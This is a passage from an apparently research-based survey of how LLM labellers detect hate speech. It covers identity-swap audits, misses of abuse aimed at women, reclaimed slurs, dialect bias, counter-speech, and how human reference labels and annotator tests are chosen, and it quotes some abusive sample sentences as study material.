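Wang and Song used fixed word patterns to search all the reasons for such contrasts. They counted a template if the reason given for the missed statement was that no group was targeted or that the hostility was personal, while the reason given for a correctly labelled version referred to protected status. The contrast appeared in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates about women, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6. In the correctly labelled versions, at most 7% of the reasons treated the hostility as personal.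 Hy4's misses on immigrants were different. For example, it treated a statement that more immigrants in government would ruin the country as commentary on immigration policy.

The difference in wording may justify some of the difference in labels. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's group. A threat to murder "that woman" may therefore be weaker evidence of group hatred than the same threat against "that trans person", and a human reader might draw the same distinction. But this doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

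A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced the label. The prompt asked for the label first, so the model may have come up with the reason afterwards. Hasan and colleagues asked 17 older models to justify their labels for Bangla comments. Most of the explanations scored above 94% in similarity to human-written ones, even for models that labelled the comments badly. The similarity measure tends to give high scores to almost anything, so the figure is weak evidence of the explanations' quality, but it does show that a plausible reason does not guarantee a correct label.

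### Adding a definition

Wang and Song tried an obvious remedy by repeating the test with HateCheck's own definition of hate speech in the prompt. It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it, and lists sex among the protected characteristics.

| Excess miss rate (points) | Without definition | With definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 |
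| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM, women | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 |

Giving the models the definition didn't close the gap for women. It may have narrowed it, since DeepSeek's figure fell by about two-fifths, but neither that change nor Hy4's was statistically significant. The models' explanations stayed much the same. Even when given the definition, DeepSeek's explanation was still that a threat to murder "that woman" did not target her as a member of a protected group, although it labelled the threat as hate speech when the target belonged to any of the other six groups.

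Adding the definition made Hy4 worse at detecting abuse aimed at immigrants. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 statements it had caught without the definition, on the ground that immigrants were not listed. The increase in misses was statistically significant. Researchers who add a definition should therefore name every group they intend to cover and repeat the test, because the new prompt is a new configuration.

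### Errors that all four models shared

If four models each mislabel 20% of some type of statement and their errors are independent, all four will mislabel the same statement only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. Wang and Song made this calculation separately for each type of statement in HateCheck, so that types that are hard for every model would not inflate the result. They found 26 statements that all four models got wrong, compared with about 2.7 expected from independent errors, a ratio of 9.5 (95% interval 5.7 to 15.8).

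Of these 26 statements, 24 insulted individuals ("You are human garbage," for example) or targets that are not protected groups. HateCheck labels these 24 as not hateful because they do not attack anyone for belonging to a protected group, but all four models labelled them hateful. The prompt did not define "hate speech," so the models may have disagreed with HateCheck about the term's meaning more than they failed to understand the sentences.

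The shared errors also make the reasons given for labels on posts about women harder to accept. Hy4 labelled "You are human garbage" as hateful even though it attacks one person, but did not label "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful because it supposedly attacks one person.

These results suggest that a study of identity-targeted abuse based on these labels would wrongly count personal insults and miss some of the abuse aimed at women. Having four models vote would recover some of the missed abuse, because MiniMax and GLM caught most of the statements that Hy4 missed. Voting would not remove the personal insults, because all four models mislabel them in the same way.

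Having people review the labels a model is unsure of would not reliably help either. MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors, and the models were about as confident in their errors about one group as about another. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, also found that LLMs labelling hate speech were too confident for their stated certainty to be useful.

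The audit is limited by its short, blunt English templates, which lack the threads, images and private jokes that surround real posts. It also covers only four models, all from Chinese companies and mostly fast, low-cost versions. Large models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI may show a smaller gap, a larger one or a gap for a different group. The method is more useful than the figures, because any project can run the same templates through its own labeller in an afternoon.

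### Which targets models detect best

Evidence from collected posts agrees with the audit about women but is less consistent about other groups. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The models date from 2025 and are small by current standards, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They labelled 666 hateful and 666 harmless texts from an existing collection for each of ten target groups, using 30 versions of the prompt.

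Their main measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher hate score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows averages over the eight models for five of the groups. The false-alarm rates and the labelled shares are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Target | AUC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Labelled hateful (truth: 50%) |
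|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.69 | 21% | 54% | 67% |
| Christians | 0.67 | 46% | 32% | 43% |
| Muslims | 0.59 | 47% | 41% | 47% |
| Black people | 0.58 | 38% | 51% | 56% |
| Women | 0.57 | 46% | 45% | 49% |

Detection AUC is highest for abuse aimed at LGBTQ+ people and lowest for abuse aimed at women, though the lowest-scoring groups are nearly tied. Each of the eight models did best on LGBTQ+ or Christian targets and worst on women or Black people, so a single unusual model can't explain the pattern.

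Each group has exactly the same proportion of hateful texts, but a researcher counting the models' labels would conclude that LGBTQ+ people receive far more hate than Christians, by 67% to 43%. Detection is worst for women, yet their total is the most accurate of the five groups, and almost exactly right, because the models' many misses and many false alarms cancel out. The group with the best detection has the least accurate total.

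Debevc and colleagues caution that this is not a complete audit of fairness. The texts about each group are different, so abuse of women in this collection may be more subtle, or its human labels less reliable. Only a matched test like the identity swap can show whether the model applies a different standard to each group or the posts about some groups are harder to label.

Results for sexuality differ between studies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, on 7,838 texts that other language models had written. Its F1 was highest for religion (89.6) and lowest for sexuality (78.3), with gender at 84.2. Part of the conflict comes from what the categories contain. Their "sexuality" category includes straight people, the subgroup with the lowest score (63.5), and their "gender" category includes men, who had one of the lowest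 (73.8).

False alarms could also explain part of it. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reran a similar test and found that most detectors wrongly flagged many harmless sentences about gay people. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in this group and wrongly flagged 508 others, including sentences that praised gay people. A labeller that reacts to the mention of a group will miss little of the abuse aimed at it, so its score can depend heavily on whether the measure penalises false alarms. But false alarms can't be the whole explanation, because Llama Guard 3 also missed 27% of the hate about sexuality, a larger share than in any other category.

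The results give good reason to check labels on abuse of women in particular, but they don't support a general ranking of groups that a researcher could apply to an untested model.

### How far models disagree about the same sentence

The result can depend as much on the model as on the group. Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and scored them with seven systems, all from 2024 or earlier: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, the moderation tools of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective.

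The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation tool. Average scores ran from 0.42 to 0.94 for hateful sentences about "woke people", but only from 0.81 to 1.00 for the most severe slur against Black people. The systems agreed most about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least about education and interest groups such as animal rights activists, which many definitions of hate speech don't cover.

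These scores overstate how much the systems disagree about labels, because their scales differ. OpenAI's tool appears to flag a sentence once its score passes about 0.40, and Mistral's once it passes about 0.63. Two systems can therefore give a sentence different scores but the same label.

For the four general-purpose LLMs, though, the cut-off depended on the group. Fasching and Lelkes asked each model for both a score and a yes-or-no answer, and estimated the score at which the answer switched to yes. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for Christians, around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Applying one cut-off to all of a model's scores will therefore give different results from asking the same model for a label, and the difference will be larger for some groups than for others.

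### Implicit hate

Implicit hate conveys hostility through metaphor, sarcasm, insinuation or references that only some readers recognise, rather than through slurs or direct statements of hatred. In one Persian tweet, the writer calls for Iran's clerics to be hanged by asking them what colour of rope they would prefer, though none of the words is hateful.

Bokaei and colleagues had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. The speakers labelled 31% of the tweets as hateful, and 7% of the hateful tweets as implicit. But implicit tweets made up 22% of the hateful tweets missed by GPT-5, a 2025 model given no examples, and 31% of those missed by a Llama 3 model that the researchers had trained on the human labels. If 7% of the hateful tweets in the test set were also implicit, GPT-5 was nearly four times as likely to miss an implicit hateful tweet as an explicit one,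 and the Llama model was about six times as likely.

The trained model had a macro-F1 of 79.0 but found less than 4% of the implicit hate. The 4% figure is rough, since a test set of 2,000 tweets would contain only about 43 such cases. GPT-5 did better on implicit hate but also flagged harmless metaphors as hateful.

The 7% may understate how common implicit hate is. Half of the tweets came from sampling equally from every level of an older classifier's hate score. This overrepresents high-scoring tweets, which are rare in an ordinary collection, and a classifier probably gives its highest scores to open abuse.

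People also find implicit hate hard to identify. Agreement among the three annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. It was lowest, at 0.43, on tweets that relied on cultural or historical references, mainly because not all the annotators recognised the references. Some of the posts counted as model misses are therefore ones that one of the three annotators would also have missed.

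Results in English are similar. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) tested implicit hate against six groups, and ordinary prompting methods detected between 42% and 59% of it. Detection rose to 75% when the labelling model consulted other agents, each representing one of the communities. Without the consultation, performance was especially poor on hate against women and LGBTQ people. The LGBTQ result again conflicts with those of Debevc and colleagues, whose models did best on LGBTQ+ targets. It suggests that a model can react strongly to open abuse of a group but miss coded abuse.

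While some studies find too little sensitivity, *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reported that Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8×7B and GPT-3.5 were excessively sensitive when labelling implicit hate. Those models are now very old, and the nearest recent equivalent is probably GPT-5's false alarms on Persian metaphors. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that models with more safety training were more accurate on implicit and explicit hate than "uncensored" ones (69.0% against 64.1%), but every model had serious trouble with irony.

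### Evidence from Bangla

Bangla has hundreds of millions of speakers but far fewer labelled posts than English, and the evidence is mixed on whether models flag too little or too much hate in it. In the comments that Pramanik and colleagues studied, three of four chatbots flagged far less hate than people did. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) warns that models flag legitimate political speech and satire as hate because they rely on surface patterns and lack context.

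Some of this conflict comes from differing definitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* counts "You cannot do anything", posted with an emoji, as hate, but under HateCheck's definition it would be a personal insult. Hasan and colleagues' collection includes a comment demanding that a man named Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the Bangladesh Cricket Board. They label it as violence, one of five kinds of hateful content in their scheme, although it threatens one man and mentions no group.

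In one of that study's tests, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of only about 42%, but it had to choose among six overlapping labels, including "offensive", "harmful" and "harassment". Scores rose when the researchers removed some of the labels, especially "offensive". A model that labels a "harmful" comment "offensive" has still detected the abuse, so an F1 of 42% doesn't mean that it missed more than half of the hateful comments.

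The study reports large effects of identity, but it doesn't show that models apply different standards to different targets, because Hasan and colleagues changed the identity that the prompt gave to the annotator, not the group in the comment. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels depending on whether the prompt told it to label as a journalist or a non-journalist, which is a reason to leave such roles out of a labelling prompt. Testing measurement invariance in Bangla would require a set of templates like HateCheck's, written by people who know how abuse of each group sounds in that language.

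## Reclaimed slurs, dialect and counter-speech: false alarms about the targets of abuse

People in a targeted group quote the abuse they receive, argue with it and sometimes use slurs among friends. An LLM labeller that flags posts for containing a slur will flag theirs along with their attackers'.

| Post | What the writer is doing |
|---|---|
| "That's only natural for a queer like you." | Attacking someone |
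| "We fought hard for queer rights." | Expressing pride |
| "A man at the bus stop called me a queer." | Reporting abuse |
| "Calling people queers won't make the bus come any faster." | Answering abuse |
| "Look at you, you old queer." | Greeting a friend or insulting a stranger |

The first two posts are statements from HateCheck. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) pairs them because they use the same word for opposite purposes. The other three are invented. The text is probably enough to label the first four posts. The label for the last one depends on whether the author is queer, who the post addresses and how well the two know each other. A dataset of posts rarely records any of this.

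### How a targeted community comes to look hostile

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by gay users. Among both gay users and everyone else, 2% of posts are hateful. Another 10% of the gay users' posts are harmless but quote abuse or contain a reclaimed slur. An LLM flags every hateful post and half of these harmless ones.

| Authors | Truly hateful | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
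| Gay users (1,000 posts) | 20 (2%) | 70 (7%) |
| Other users (9,000 posts) | 180 (2%) | 180 (2%) |

The labels are 99.5% accurate, but gay users appear three and a half times as hateful as everyone else. If the researcher counts hate by target instead of by author, the same 50 false alarms will probably be counted as abuse aimed at gay people. The error would also grow after an attack on a gay bar, because more gay users would post about abuse they had suffered and would be wrongly labelled as hateful.

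Similarly, in a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (cited by Sabadin and colleagues), a toxicity scorer rated the Twitter accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attributed this to "mock impoliteness", a style of friendly insult that helps people cope with hostility.

### An audit of three reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether models can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. About half came from Twitter, and nearly all the rest came from Dynahate, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and the majority vote was the reference label. About 59% of the posts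 were labelled as reclaimed uses.

The audit covered four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Most date from 2024 and many are small, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The systems' agreement with the community labels was close to chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 depending on the system. It was highest for the b-word and almost always negative for the n-word, where the best result was Llama 3.1's 0.04. A labeller that called every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. Those two systems share a base model, so their results are barely independent.

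WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its overall accuracy of 37% implies that it flagged only about nine in ten of the derogatory ones. Its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, which may explain why it did badly on social media posts. But the moderation systems as a group were not consistently better or worse than the general-purpose models.

### What adding definitions did

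ShieldGemma reads a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. Chance and Chang added a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 for the reclaimed class rose from 0.45 to 0.64. That looks like a large improvement, but calling every post reclaimed would have scored higher still:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 1}{0.59 + 1} \approx 0.74$$

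ShieldGemma improved mostly by flagging fewer posts of every kind. The average probability it gave for a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. This difference may not mean that the model had learned to tell them apart, because it varied by slur. For the n-word the two falls were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the probability fell further for derogatory posts (0.05 against 0.02). A project that made the same change would wrongly flag fewer reclaimed posts but probably miss more real abuse.

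For the models that write out an answer, the new prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 moved closer to the community labels. Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse, since most of the labels they changed had been right. The models repeated the definitions when explaining their labels, whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word that appears only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations for labelling the n-word derogatory.

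The new prompt also added an instruction that the annotators had been given, to assume that the author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that assumption and not from the definitions, and some of the original disagreement may have arisen because the annotators and models had different instructions.

### Whether one correct label exists

The posts and labels come from a corpus that *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) built to study disagreement within communities. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators for each slur.

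| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is in the group, is the slur reclaimed? | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Should a platform treat the post as hate speech if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| And if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The audit's reference labels come from the question in the first row. Community members agreed on it no better than chance for the n-word, so their majority vote is a very unreliable standard, and even an excellent model might have got a kappa near zero. Both people and models agreed most on the b-word and least on the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. That may be true, but noisier reference labels could produce the same pattern. Noisy labels can't explain the errors of WildGuard,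 however, which flagged everything that any majority called reclaimed.

The annotators disagreed for several reasons. One took a tweet about women wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. In interviews, a trans annotator said the f-word belonged mainly to gay men who are not trans, and so felt like an outsider to it. Another distinguished the n-word ending in "-a", which Black speakers more often reclaim, from the form ending in "-er", which more strongly signals malice. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so they can't represent whole communities. But even this fairly similar group agreed unanimously on only 11% to 13% of posts when the two kinds of reclamation counted as one label.

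Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement is a real feature of reclaimed language, not annotator error. Whether a post has a single correct label seems to depend on the question annotators are asked. There is usually a correct answer about what the author meant, though annotators may have no way to find it. But if the question is whether the community would want the post removed, and a third of its members say yes, the accurate label is "a third". Even knowing that the author is in the group isn't enough to label the post, because people also use these words to demean others in their own group.

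Without information about a post's author, a system's labels still depend on some assumption about who wrote it, even if nobody chose that assumption. Perspective scored posts containing the n-word as if the author were not Black. Its scores differed by 0.14 on average from the share of annotators who would report the post if that were true, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if the author were Black. For the b-word, its scores were slightly closer to annotators' judgments if the author was a woman (a difference of 0.18, against 0.22).

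An obvious remedy is to give the labeller the author's profile. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes MultiPRIDE, a shared research task on reclaimed LGBTQ+ language in Italian, Spanish and English, which has one track with only the tweet's text and another that adds details such as the author's profile description. A profile that includes "proud lesbian" is clearly relevant. But Chance and colleagues oppose predicting identity when a profile doesn't state it, because that would support surveillance. A labeller given profiles might also judge authors instead of posts, as the sarcasm classifiers that used past tweets did.

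### African American English

Dialect can cause false alarms even when a text contains no slur. African American English has its own consistent grammar, with forms such as "ain't nobody". In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five showed the same bias. Sabadin and colleagues recount that part of the problem was in the human labels, because annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

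Those were small classifiers from before the LLM era, but newer models seem to have a similar bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 LLMs in early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models labelled 20 confrontational or frustrated messages, each written in both standard English and African American English. On average, they called the African American English version toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. The toxicity gap was in this direction for 18 of the 19 models. The anger gap was in this direction for all 19, but was statistically significant for only nine.

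The experiment used only 20 messages, the same ones for all 19 models, so a few odd sentences could affect every result. Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not sound like real speech. Each batch also mixed the two dialects, which could have made the contrast more noticeable than in a normal collection. The dialect gap may be smaller for calm posts. Still, it was much larger than the effect of names in a separate experiment, where a Black name raised the rate of "aggressive" labels by only about 1 point. Removing usernames before labelling would probably do little to reduce the dialect gap.

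Sentiment labels can also change with dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 tweets in African American English. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into African American English, and six open models labelled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. The second column below shows the published result. The third is a rough estimate, based on the study's other agreement scores, of how often the label changed between the original tweet and its back-translation.

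| Model | Label changed between dialects | Label changed within the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 21% | 8% |
| Phi-3 14B | 22% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 47% |

For the first four models, changing the dialect altered the label far more often than rewording the tweet in the same dialect did. The last two look worst in the second column, but they changed their labels almost as often when the dialect stayed the same, so most of their changes look like noise. These results also don't show which way the labels moved. A study comparing the mood of Black and white users would be badly affected if African American English pushed labels toward "negative", and less affected if the changes went both ways.

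The evidence of dialect bias is therefore stronger for toxicity and anger than for sentiment. For stance, the dialect gaps described earlier were small enough to be due to chance. Törnberg warns that comparing a model's labels with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. The set may contain few posts in the dialect, and the people who labelled them may share the bias.

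### Counter-speech and quoted abuse

Counter-speech is a reply that opposes abuse, and it often has to repeat some of the abuse. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase, while someone who writes that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it to reject it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on hateful statements and human experts' replies to them. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the replies as hate speech (plus or minus about 5 points), GPT-3.5 Turbo 11.1%, and Perspective about 20%. On a larger set that also included replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken a mention for a use in a separate test, but only 4.5% of those it had read correctly. Prompts that explained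 the distinction between use and mention reduced the errors, so instructions seem to help here, unlike with reclaimed slurs, perhaps because the needed evidence is usually in the text.

Error rates were far higher on HateCheck, where *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three older open models with several definitions of hate speech. The table gives the average share of harmless statements that each model got wrong.

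| Harmless statement | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Reclaimed slur | 71% | under 23% | 48% |

The models were weaker than GPT-4, but the texts also differ. The replies Gligorić and colleagues used often argue at some length and share, on average, only three or four consecutive words with the post they answer. HateCheck's statements are short, so the quoted hate can make up most of the text. Real replies that repeat a whole insult and add "delete this" are probably more like HateCheck's statements.

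Current LLMs have very likely improved on this. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four models, and all had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck. A score that high means each model flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless statements, which include counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, even if it caught every hateful one. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training.

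Small specialised systems still often make these errors. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety tools, found that Qwen3Guard 0.6B, a small moderation model from 2025, flagged about 65% of counter-speech and 52% of reclaimed slurs.

### When it makes sense to flag anyway

A labeller that doesn't know who is speaking may still be right to flag an ambiguous slur. If the probability that the post is abusive is $p$, a miss costs $c_M$ and a false alarm costs $c_F$, flagging has the lower expected cost when

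$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

About 41% of the posts in the slur audit were derogatory. Suppose a flag only sends a post to a human moderator, and missing abuse is four times as bad as wasting the moderator's time. A post should then be flagged if the probability that it is derogatory is above 20%, so a system whose only information is that a post contains one of these slurs should flag it. If a flag deletes the post, and wrongly silencing someone is as bad as leaving abuse online, the threshold is 50% and the system should leave the post up. WildGuard's behaviour would be defensible only in the first case.

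The same trade-off appears in the English results of Sabadin and colleagues. The harmless texts in the English data include counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and ordinary mentions of groups, while the hateful texts are all implicit.

| System | Harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 61% | 1% |

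The keyword list is worse than either version of Qwen3Guard on both measures. The choice between PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard depends on how serious each kind of error is. A low false-alarm rate alone does not show that a model treats a language's speakers fairly. Of the 11 languages tested, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged the smallest share of harmless texts in Hindi written in Latin letters (20%), but it missed 77% of the implicit hate in that language.

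Flagging every ambiguous post is harder to defend in a dataset, because the flags are counted. Suppose a phrase appears in 100 posts by members of a group, 10 of them abusive, and in 100 posts by outsiders, 90 of them abusive. A labeller that is given only the phrase and flags every post reports 200 cases of abuse when there are 100. Storing a probability of 50% for each post gives the right total, but it attributes 50 cases to members and 50 to outsiders, so members appear five times as abusive as they are. No rule for labelling the text can correct that comparison without information about the speakers.

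## Human reference labels, and when a model may replace an annotator

An LLM labeller's miss rate depends on whose labels count as correct. Reference labels usually come from one of four sources, and each suits a different research question.

| Source of the label | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The author | What do the people posting about the buses think of them? | Researchers can rarely ask the author |
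| The majority of readers | How will a typical reader take this post? | Minority readings disappear |
| Trained experts | Does the post meet a written definition, such as a law or a platform's rule? | Experts may miss slang and in-jokes |
| Members of the affected group | Does the post demean the people it is about? | Members are harder to recruit and often disagree |

No model can match all four sources, because their labels differ. On the iSarcasm tweets, for example, writers' and readers' labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.51. A study of whether abuse drives women off a platform needs women's judgements, since a post that most men would ignore may still make women leave. For a study of whether the platform enforces its own rules, people who know the rules are a better reference. Majority labels from crowd workers are often the cheapest, so it is tempting to use them for all of these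 questions.

### Carelessness and real disagreement

Two annotators may disagree because one of them clicked the wrong button, because they read the post equally carefully but apply different standards, or because the codebook is unclear. Having annotators label some posts again a week later helps to separate the first two causes, since most slips will disappear but a difference in standards will recur. Including posts with an obvious answer helps to identify annotators who aren't reading. If the codebook is unclear, the annotators will usually agree once someone clarifies the rule.

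A majority vote works well against slips. If three annotators each mislabel a random 10% of posts on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

By the same arithmetic, majority voting hides real disagreement. Suppose a third of readers sincerely consider a post hateful. The majority of three randomly chosen readers will call it hateful 26% of the time, and the majority of nine only 14% of the time. With enough readers, the label will almost always be "not hateful", and the dataset will contain no sign that a third of readers disagree.

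Such posts are common. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, used three collections in which three people had labelled each post as hate speech or not. The annotators were unanimous on 87% of posts in a Spanish collection, but on only about 70% in each of two English ones. In one of the English collections, the researchers had removed every post that any annotator found unclear. They argue that kappa treats all disagreement as error, when some of it is legitimate variation in how people see a post. Storing every annotator's label, with a code for who gave it, preserves that variation, whereas storing only the most common label loses it.

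### Annotators, targets and personas

Disagreement about hate speech depends partly on who the annotator is and whom the post attacks. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) examines this in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains about 136,000 labels from some 8,500 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers reported their age, gender, race, religion, politics and other attributes, and the corpus records which groups each post targets.

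The method compares annotators who share an attribute with all other annotators, on the same posts. Suppose women and other annotators label posts about women, which gives 1,000 comparisons. They agree in 800, the women give the more hateful label in 150, and the others do so in 50. Bias intensity is the balance of the disagreements, and bias prevalence is how common they are:

$$I = \frac{150 - 50}{150 + 50} = 0.5 \qquad P = \frac{150 + 50}{1000} = 0.2$$

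Careless errors would tend to cancel out and leave the intensity near zero. The measure shows only that the groups' standards differ, not which group is right.

Giorgi and colleagues found such biases across many combinations of annotator and target, with marked differences in intensity and prevalence. Human reference labels can therefore violate measurement invariance too. If annotators are stricter about abuse of some groups than of others, an LLM that matches their labels perfectly will reproduce the double standard.

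Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Muslim woman, in order to get labels that reflect a group's judgements. Giorgi and colleagues gave such personas to four small open models from 2023 and 2024 (3.8 to 10.7 billion parameters). The models' labels showed biases, but these differed significantly from the biases of the people the models were imitating. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which demographic personas improved accuracy on subjective tasks, so a persona may sometimes help a model match a reference label without reproducing a group's judgements.

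Personas can also exaggerate differences between people. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, used the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, a popular personality test that many psychologists consider unreliable. They asked 293 students and university staff whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech, then gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the same 16 types as personas.

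The ESFP and ENFP types differ in only one of the questionnaire's four dimensions. People of both types labelled between 60% and 68% of the 20 tweets as hate speech. With the ESFP persona, Qwen2.5 7B favoured "yes" for every tweet in the larger collection from which those 20 came. With the ENFP persona, it gave a different answer for 63% of them, so it must have labelled only about 37% as hate speech, a gap of 63 points between personas compared with less than 8 between people.

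The direction of the effect could also be wrong. People with "feeling" types tended to label more tweets as hate speech, but in the models, "thinking" personas generally increased confidence that a text was hateful. Some types had few respondents, and larger models may imitate people better. Even so, these results are a good reason to check persona labels against labels from members of a group before reporting them as that group's opinion.

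### Comparing a model with one more person

A kappa of 0.3 between an LLM's labels and the human majority may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how well people agree with each other. Piot and colleagues therefore compared each person with the other two annotators, and made the equivalent comparison for three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In the two English collections, people averaged kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. The best model, Mistral Nemo, reached about 0.24 and 0.22, and the other two were near zero.

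The set-up may have lowered those two models' agreement with people. The prompt gave no definition of hate speech and allowed only a one-word output, even though one of the models was trained to reason before answering. Despite the low agreement, the models' labels ranked hate speech classifiers in much the same order as human labels did. Labels can therefore be good enough to choose the better of two classifiers but too inaccurate to measure how much hate speech a platform has.

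### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. It asks whether using the model is at least as good as hiring one more annotator, allowing for the model's lower cost:

1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 posts.
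2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each post, they calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
3. Whichever has the larger share is closer to the group on that post, and equal shares are a tie. The average difference $\bar{d}$ is the proportion of posts on which the person was closer minus the proportion on which the model was closer.
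4. A paired t-test checks whether $\bar{d}$ is reliably below an allowance $\varepsilon$. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

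With $n$ posts and a standard deviation of $s$ for the differences, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

In an invented example, three trained students, Ada, Ben and Chloe, label 100 posts as sarcastic or not, and the allowance is 0.15. With two possible labels and three annotators, a student can be closer than the model to the other two students' labels only when all three students agree and the model contradicts them. This happens on 10 posts, so the count is 10 for each student. The model is closer when one student disagrees with the other two and the model's label matches theirs.

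| Left out | Person closer | Model closer | Tie | $\bar{d}$ | p-value | Threshold | Model wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 14 | 76 | −0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 | Yes |
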